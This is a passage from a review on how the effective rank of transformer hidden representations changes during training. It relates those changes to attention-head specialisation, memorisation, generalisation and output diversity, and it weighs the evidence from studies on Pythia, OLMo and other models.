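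Wang and colleagues found that attention outputs in Llama-3.1-8B have an effective rank of about 60% of the width. This is consistent with overlapping subspaces, but it does not show that training created the overlap. A square random matrix already has an effective rank of only about 80% of its width when the rank is computed from the entropy of its singular values. Random output matrices could therefore account for part of the gap between 60% and full width, and only a comparison with the same model at step 0 would show how much training added.

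Most of Cirrincione's theorems also concern exact rank. One shows that, for fixed weights, adding an attention layer's output to the residual stream increases the exact rank for almost every input that does not already have full rank. Most of the variance can still gather along a few directions. Cirrincione leaves open whether effective rank rises, falls or oscillates during training, and whether head specialization drives it.

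### Rank and specialization in a single run

Tracking rank and head specialisation during one training run can show whether they at least change together. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) did something close to this in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, but they tracked the ranks of weight matrices rather than of hidden representations. They trained a one-layer model with two heads and no feed-forward layer to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50.

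The circuit rank here is the sum, over all attention heads, of the exact ranks of two tables per head. One table shows how strongly each number attends to each other number, and the other shows how attending to a number changes the scores of the possible outputs. Each table starts with a rank of 48, the head dimension, so the circuit rank for two heads starts at 192.

The model learned to sort within the first few hundred steps, while its two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. The circuit rank stayed constant at first, then began to drop as the heads divided the numbers between them, each copying ranges that the other did not. The local learning coefficient (LLC) fell at the same time, which suggests that separate ranges are a simpler solution than overlapping ones.

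The circuit rank adds up the heads' ranks separately, so it can fall as heads specialise even if the rank of the activations does not. Suppose two heads each start by copying nearly all 51 numbers, with a rank of 48 each, and later one copies 26 numbers and the other copies the remaining 25. The sum of their ranks falls from 96 to 51, but together the heads can still write 51 different signals, so the rank of the activations need not fall.

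Weight decay can also lower the circuit rank on its own. In a version of the model without layer normalisation, the circuit rank fell considerably while the model sorted with only 20% accuracy and its heads had not yet divided the numbers among themselves. The local learning coefficient (LLC) began to fall only later, when the heads divided the numbers. A falling weight rank is therefore not a reliable sign of specialisation.

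The kind of specialization also depended on the data. When neighboring numbers in the sorted lists were closer together, with an average gap of about 2.2 instead of 4.7, the heads first divided the numbers between them and then abandoned the division. One head ended up copying every number, while the other attended to the same numbers and slightly reduced their scores, which is called copy suppression. These heads do different things but use much the same directions, so their specialization gives little reason to expect a higher rank. With even more uniform gaps, one head's tables became orders of magnitude smaller than the other's, an extreme case of the imbalance in the last row of the earlier table.

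### The order of events in Pythia

With public checkpoints, researchers can compare when heads specialise and when rank changes in larger models. In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2.1 billion tokens. Their induction scores rise sharply, then level off or decline slightly. The timing roughly agrees with earlier work by Olsson and colleagues (2022), who saw induction heads form in other models after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, equivalent to steps 1,200 to 2,400 at Pythia's 2.1 million tokens per step.

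The early drop in rank ends before induction heads form. Billa found the lowest rank between steps 32 and 256, and the recovery had begun well before step 1,000. Induction heads therefore cannot have caused the drop or started the recovery, but they could have contributed to the later part of the expansion, which continued for thousands of steps.

Induction heads may have started to form somewhat earlier than this date, because Yin and Steinhardt examined only eight checkpoints per model and Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. They also used the models that EleutherAI trained on a deduplicated version of The Pile, so if the rank studies used the standard models, the comparison combines two training runs. Neither problem seems large enough to move the formation of induction heads before step 256.

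Other heads may specialize sooner, however. Induction is fairly complex, and the induction score does not measure simpler behavior, such as attending to the previous token. Heads that do something simpler could change early, around the start of the recovery, without affecting any induction score.

Function-vector heads appear at around step 16,000 and strengthen gradually until the end of training, a period that overlaps with both the expansion of rank and its late decline. But in Pythia-2.8B, rank starts to decline much earlier on some texts than on others, even though the heads are the same, so their growth alone cannot determine whether rank rises or falls.

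Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads and found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no heads changed in the opposite direction. A model can therefore gain one kind of specialized head by losing some of another, and a total count of specialized heads would not show the change.

Differences between layers weakly suggest that head specialisation and rank are linked. In Pythia-1.4B, heads diverged first in the middle of the network. In Billa's small models that learned modular arithmetic, the middle layers regained rank while the last layer stayed compressed. These results are consistent with diverging heads restoring rank, since the middle layers should then recover first. But the two observations come from very different networks, and Im and colleagues examined heads in only three layers.

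### Fewer, wider heads

Changing the shape of the heads tests more directly whether heads affect the rank of the stream. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained language models with 0.6 billion parameters that differed only in how they divided a fixed total of 2,048 attention dimensions among heads. In the layers that can attend to the whole text, the models had 16 heads of dimension 128, 8 of dimension 256 or 4 of dimension 512.

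Tokui and colleagues computed the effective rank of the residual stream on texts of 32,000 tokens, averaging the singular values over 300 examples and three training runs. Models with wider heads generally had higher rank, most clearly in layers 7 to 19. The difference already existed at the end of pretraining and persisted after further training on long texts, even when Tokui and colleagues froze the attention matrices during that stage.

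They also counted retrieval heads, which attend to the relevant passage in a long text. After the further training, the models had 7, 8.3 and 6.3 retrieval heads on average, from the narrowest heads to the widest. These made up about 7% of 96 heads in the narrow-headed model and 26% of 24 heads in the wide-headed model. The models with higher rank therefore had a larger share of their attention parameters in specialized heads.

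This association fits the prediction that specialization raises rank, but the head dimension could also affect rank directly. A head of dimension 512 can write into four times as many directions as one of dimension 128, regardless of its job. The models with the fewest heads had the highest rank, which goes against a simple version of the prediction in which more heads with more distinct jobs always mean a higher rank. Tokui and colleagues compared models only at the end of training stages, so their results do not show whether rank and specialization rose together.

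### An experiment that could separate the two effects

The list-sorting study followed head specialisation and weight rank in a single run, while the head-dimension study changed the heads and measured the rank of the residual stream. A more conclusive experiment would track activation rank and head specialisation at the same checkpoints while deliberately changing one of them.

A suitable model would be a small language model with a width of 768 and 12 heads per layer, trained on ordinary text. Researchers could save checkpoints every few steps at first and less often later. At each checkpoint, they would run the same texts through the model and compute the participation ratio and both versions of the entropy rank, separately for the summed attention output and the residual stream. For the heads, they would record induction scores, the similarity of attention patterns, correlations between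 the heads' outputs, and the principal angles between their output subspaces.

The interventions should separate what heads read from what they write:

| Version of the model | Attention patterns | Output subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Free to differ | Free to differ |
| Shared patterns | Same for all heads in a layer | Free to differ |
| Shared outputs | Free to differ | Same for all heads in a layer |
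| Fully shared | Same for all heads in a layer | Same for all heads in a layer |

In the version with shared patterns, all the heads in a layer attend to the same tokens, but the layer can still write into all 768 dimensions. In the version with shared outputs, the heads can attend to different tokens but write into the same 64 dimensions. The fully shared version is easy to build: if all the heads in a layer start with identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay the same throughout training.

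If specialised attention drives the recovery of rank, the recovery should shrink when the heads share attention patterns, even though their output matrices can still differ. If the recovery depends on the number of available output directions, the version with shared outputs should recover less than the one with shared patterns. If Cirrincione's conjecture is correct, the principal angles in the standard model should shrink as its heads become more directional, and the rank of the summed attention output should fall.

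Unequal variance between the heads' outputs could hide any of these effects. To check for this, researchers could rescale the outputs to equal variance after training and recompute the rank of their sum. If the rank falls during training without the rescaling but not with it, the fall comes from a few heads coming to dominate the sum, not from overlapping subspaces.

Sharing weights also makes a model worse at predicting text, which might by itself change the rank. The versions should therefore be compared at equal prediction error as well as at equal training steps. Varying the amount of training data would be another check, since the results for BERT suggest that larger datasets produce more specialized heads without any change to the architecture. If rank changed with the number of specialized heads across dataset sizes as well as across the four versions, the link would be hard to attribute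 to side effects of sharing weights.

Researchers could also run the reverse intervention by changing the rank and observing the heads, for example by adding a small penalty that keeps the participation ratio of the residual stream from falling in the first few hundred steps, and checking whether heads diverge sooner. Noci and colleagues showed that nearly parallel tokens give the query and key matrices weak gradients, so a less collapsed stream could speed up specialization. Early rank might then affect how quickly heads separate, and the separated heads might affect rank later. Each version of the experiment would need several random seeds, since the time at which heads separate depends on small differences in their starting weights.

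## What a change in rank says about a model's abilities

According to Li and colleagues, a language model memorizes short stretches of text while effective rank rises and learns to generalize while it falls. If this link were reliable, developers could track a model's progress from the spectrum of its hidden vectors without running it on test questions. Most of the evidence for the link is that rank and test scores change together within single training runs. Studies from 2026 that varied the training itself found more mixed results.

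### Memorization during the expansion

To measure memorization, Li and colleagues compared Pythia models with an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest stretch of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and predicts the next token from counts of what followed it there. For answers to the factual questions in TriviaQA, the matching stretch was four tokens or shorter in 72% of cases and longer than eight in 1.3%. The memorization score is the Spearman correlation (how well two lists agree in their ordering) between the probabilities that a Pythia model and the ∞-gram model give to the answers.

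In five Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the score rose while rank expanded, peaked late in the expansion, and then levelled off or dipped slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA jumped at about the time the score stopped rising, so most of the gain came during the contraction. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-option science exam questions, improved in both phases.

The timing is consistent across model sizes, but the labels "memorizing" and "generalizing" are less well supported. The score covers only short-range memory, and a model that has learned longer patterns will agree less with a four-token lookup however its rank changes. TriviaQA is also an odd test of generalization, because a model that answers a trivia question with no supporting text must have stored the fact during training. The jump in accuracy could therefore reflect a different kind of memory. Since SciQ accuracy improved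 both while rank rose and while it fell, neither a rise nor a fall in rank is a general sign of learning.

Li and colleagues found that n-gram memorization peaked late in the expansion, when rank was high, but *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* cites them for a link between memorization and low rank.

### Why correlations within one run are weak evidence

Across the checkpoints of each Pythia model, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and RankMe ranged from −0.64 to −0.89. For OLMo-2 1B, it was −0.62. The models therefore tended to score better at checkpoints where their rank was lower. The reported p-values are very small, down to about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

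Those p-values are calculated as if every checkpoint were an independent observation, with about 20 checkpoints for each Pythia model and about 76 for OLMo-2 1B. But neighboring checkpoints are nearly the same network. Accuracy tends to rise over a run, so it will correlate with anything else that trends up or down. For example, Pythia's learning rate falls for most of training, so it would also have a strong negative correlation with SciQ accuracy.

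The correlation between rank and accuracy also depends heavily on which checkpoints are included, even for the same model with the same abilities. Suppose accuracy rises at each of 20 checkpoints, while rank climbs to a peak and then declines without returning to its early values. If only one checkpoint comes before the peak, the Spearman correlation is −0.71. If four come before it, the correlation is −0.02, and if the series ends at the peak, it is +1.

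OLMo-2 1B may be a real example. Its correlation between RankMe and SciQ accuracy was negative, yet RankMe rose with longer pretraining across the checkpoints that Li and colleagues fine-tuned. If SciQ accuracy also rose with pretraining, as it did in Pythia, those checkpoints should give a positive correlation. The sign would then depend on which part of the run was chosen, not on the model.

In the same experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint on two instruction datasets and had another language model compare the answers. The version trained on Anthropic's dataset won 14% of comparisons at the first checkpoint and 9% at the last, which they interpret as growing sensitivity to the fine-tuning data. Robustness fell as rank rose, but pretraining was also getting longer, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. They describe their findings overall as mainly correlational.

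A better test within one run would correlate changes in accuracy between neighboring checkpoints with changes in rank, which removes the drift they share over training. Comparing several runs with different settings at the same step would be better still.

### Deleting directions from the hidden vectors

Li and colleagues also did something more direct. They deleted the principal directions with the most variance from the hidden representations, or kept only those, and measured SciQ accuracy again. Results for three of the six models are typical:

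| Model | All directions | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.225 | 0.318 | 0.849 | 0.835 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.202 | 0.327 | 0.893 | 0.906 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.308 | 0.966 | 0.970 |

With only the top ten directions, the models did no better than guessing among four options, which gives an accuracy of 0.25. With the top 50, they did little better than guessing. Removing the same directions barely lowered their accuracy.

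The test shows that a direction's variance is a poor guide to its importance, at least for SciQ. Li and colleagues conclude from it that a model needs its full spectrum, but the test stops at 50 of Pythia-1B's 2,048 directions, and perhaps 500 would be enough.

This is a problem for effective rank, which weights directions by variance. For example, the power-law spectrum with exponent 1 over 1,000 directions has an entropy rank of 180, computed on eigenvalues. Removing its top ten directions raises this to about 467. If a real model's spectrum looked like this, the deletion would more than double its rank without changing its SciQ accuracy. The late contraction, in which variance gathers along the leading directions, is also unlikely to explain the SciQ gains if the model does as well on SciQ without the leading 50. Those directions might still matter for other tasks or help the model learn.

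### Rank and the variety of answers

Li and colleagues also link rank to exploration, the ability to find a solution by trying many different answers. They measured it on problems from a 2023 American mathematics competition using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Reinforcement learning, the stage in which Tülu's rank fell, improved pass@16 after 2,400 steps but lowered pass@256.

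The two numbers measure different things. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@k of 0.50 for every k. A model that solves every problem on 2% of attempts has a pass@k of 0.28 at k = 16 and 0.99 at k = 256. A fall in pass@256 therefore means that the model now almost never solves some problems it used to solve occasionally.

It is doubtful that rank tracks this kind of variety in general. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that earlier studies saw answers become less diverse during reinforcement learning and even during supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which Tülu's rank rose. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared base models, models that had only reinforcement learning, and models that had the full post-training pipeline. Averaged over 15 tasks, diversity was highest in the base models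 and lowest after the full pipeline. Reinforcement learning alone preserved 99% of the base model's diversity when the rewards were for following instructions and 88% when they were for code. If diversity followed rank as Tülu's results suggest, the stages before reinforcement learning should have added variety, and models that skipped them should have been less diverse than models that had the full pipeline. These are different models from Tülu, though, so a study that measured rank and diversity in the same checkpoints could still find a link.

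The representations could also influence the answers. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, argues that when hidden features vary little, reinforcement learning systematically makes a model more confident, which reduces diversity. Intuitively, if the vectors for different contexts are alike, an update that strengthens a token in one context also strengthens it in many others. On this account, low variability before reinforcement learning matters more than a fall in rank during it.

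### 108 models with different settings

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* avoids the problem of shared drift by comparing finished models. It trained 18 variants of each of six model sizes on The Pile, varying batch size, weight decay, learning rate and the amount of training text. It then computed the effective rank of the output (unembedding) matrix and of the last token's final-layer vectors, and correlated each with the prediction error on text similar to the training data. A negative correlation means that higher rank went with lower error.

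| Adjustment | Rank of the output matrix | Rank of the final-layer vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.70 | +0.77 |
| Linear effect of model size and amount of text removed | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Standard scaling law for size and text removed | −0.72 | +0.73 |
| All training settings held constant | −0.13 | −0.12 |

Without adjustment, the models with the lowest error had high-rank output matrices and low-rank final-layer vectors. The two ways of removing the effect of size gave sharply different results, which is a reason not to rely on either. With all training settings held constant, both ranks correlated only weakly with error, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Adding either rank to a prediction based on size, compute and text explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in error.

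Much of the relationship between rank and error seems to come from the training settings. Small batches lowered the rank of the output matrix, plausibly because frequent tokens dominate the gradients. Large batches preserved the rank, but error was lowest at intermediate batch sizes. Ending training at 10% of the peak learning rate, rather than near zero, gave higher rank and higher error. Stronger weight decay raised the rank of the output matrix, the opposite of its usual effect in the grokking experiments.

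In Pythia-14M, prediction error gets worse near the end of training, just as the rank of the output matrix drops sharply. Earlier researchers had blamed the low rank, and the team also tested that explanation. An OLMo-style model of the same size, with a matching configuration except for the arrangement of its attention layers, had neither problem. When the team trained it on less text with a smaller batch, its output matrix lost much more rank, but gradually, and the error did not rise. Low rank alone therefore does not cause the late rise in error. An abrupt drop may still be a warning sign, although one Pythia model is weak evidence for that.

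All of these models are small, and the analysis of activations covers only the final layer. A link between rank and ability could appear in larger models or in middle layers. Among models of the largest size, the correlation between output-matrix rank and error remained significant with the settings held constant (−0.48), but it was calculated from only 18 models.

### An encoder that got worse as its rank rose

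Nobody knows exactly what a model trained on text should represent at each checkpoint. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, avoided this problem by training small vision transformers on simulated images generated from three known factors, two describing the shape of a pattern and one its overall intensity. Training pushed the encoder to give matching outputs for two images with the same factors. At each checkpoint, Kakati fitted a linear model to predict the factors from the frozen features and tested it on new images.

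In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the score rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. Kakati examined these nine runs and four other declining runs with a wider output network. RankMe was higher at the end of training than before the decline in all 13. RankMe after centring and the participation ratio each rose in 11. Meanwhile, the training error kept falling. More elaborate methods of reading the factors did no better, though some untried method might still recover them.

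The encoders lost a single combination of the three factors and kept the rest, and effective rank cannot detect this kind of loss. Suppose three directions carry one factor each, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.1. The participation ratio is 2.2. If training replaces the third factor with random noise of variance 1, the ratio rises to 3 even though the representation has lost a factor.

In every declining run, RankMe was highest at or after the start of the decline. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest RankMe would have lowered the score by a median of 0.21 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), the same as taking the last checkpoint. This evidence comes from one image generator and one simplified training method. Ten masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, did not decline on the same data. The experiment therefore does not establish how common such failures are,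 but it shows that rising rank does not guarantee progress.

### Lower rank with better skills

*Logic Before Language* reports the opposite combination, a lower rank with better language skills. Its 254-million-parameter model, trained first on about 2.5 billion tokens of logical derivations, had the lowest RankMe of the four conditions late in language training. At the end it averaged 87.4% on 17 language skills, against 77.3% for a model that started from random weights, and it reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of language.

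| First training stage | Mean accuracy on 17 skills | Perplexity on held-out text | Accuracy lost after removing 40% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 11.18 | 24.7% |
| Formal bracket languages | 80.3% | 11.07 | 22.0% |
| Sorting and set operations | 76.8% | 11.09 | 31.6% |
| Logic derivations | 87.4% | 11.07 | 14.4% |

(The last column is a relative loss.) The logic and bracket models predicted text equally well despite their difference in rank, so rank did not track perplexity here. Low rank was associated with resistance to pruning, the removal of weights, which makes sense if the model relies on fewer directions.

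The logic stage changed the weights in many ways, and low rank may be only one of its effects. The experiment had one full run per condition. The team also kept only tasks on which at least one of the three models with a first stage reached 80%, which could favor those models over the baseline. Still, a ten-point advantage with a lower rank is hard to reconcile with the idea that more directions mean more ability.

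### Rank as a monitor

Garrido and colleagues proposed RankMe for choosing among self-supervised image models without labeled data. The idea had some theoretical support in that setting, since spreading classes over more directions can make them easier to separate. They computed RankMe on the output of an extra network that developers usually discard after training. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, instead used the features that users receive, from 260 vision models. They found that the reliability of RankMe and other label-free metrics depended on the architecture and the training objective, and that intrinsic dimension was the most reliable metric. They hypothesize that effective rank can detect a collapse but cannot measure quality beyond that.

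The original motivation mostly doesn't apply to language models, because the next token in the text serves as the label. Next-token prediction error on held-out text takes little compute to measure, and in the 108-model study it predicted performance on unfamiliar text better than rank did. Some of the best models in that study also had a fairly low rank. Rank is therefore a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint or stopping a run early.

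Rank is more useful for noticing that a run is not training as expected. A fixed alarm threshold would not work, because healthy language models lose most of their rank in the first steps and lose some again late in training. Developers need to compare the run with a reference run that has the same architecture and settings, measuring both on the same texts with the same formula. Li and colleagues say each measurement needs around 10,000 samples. A sudden drop that does not appear in the reference run is a reason to look for a fault.

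A difference in rank can also indicate which further test to run. In the 108-model study, the smallest models trained with weak weight decay predicted held-out text well despite a very low-rank output matrix, but their error rose severely when the team stored the weights at lower numerical precision. The low rank would have been a reason to test compression before releasing such a model.
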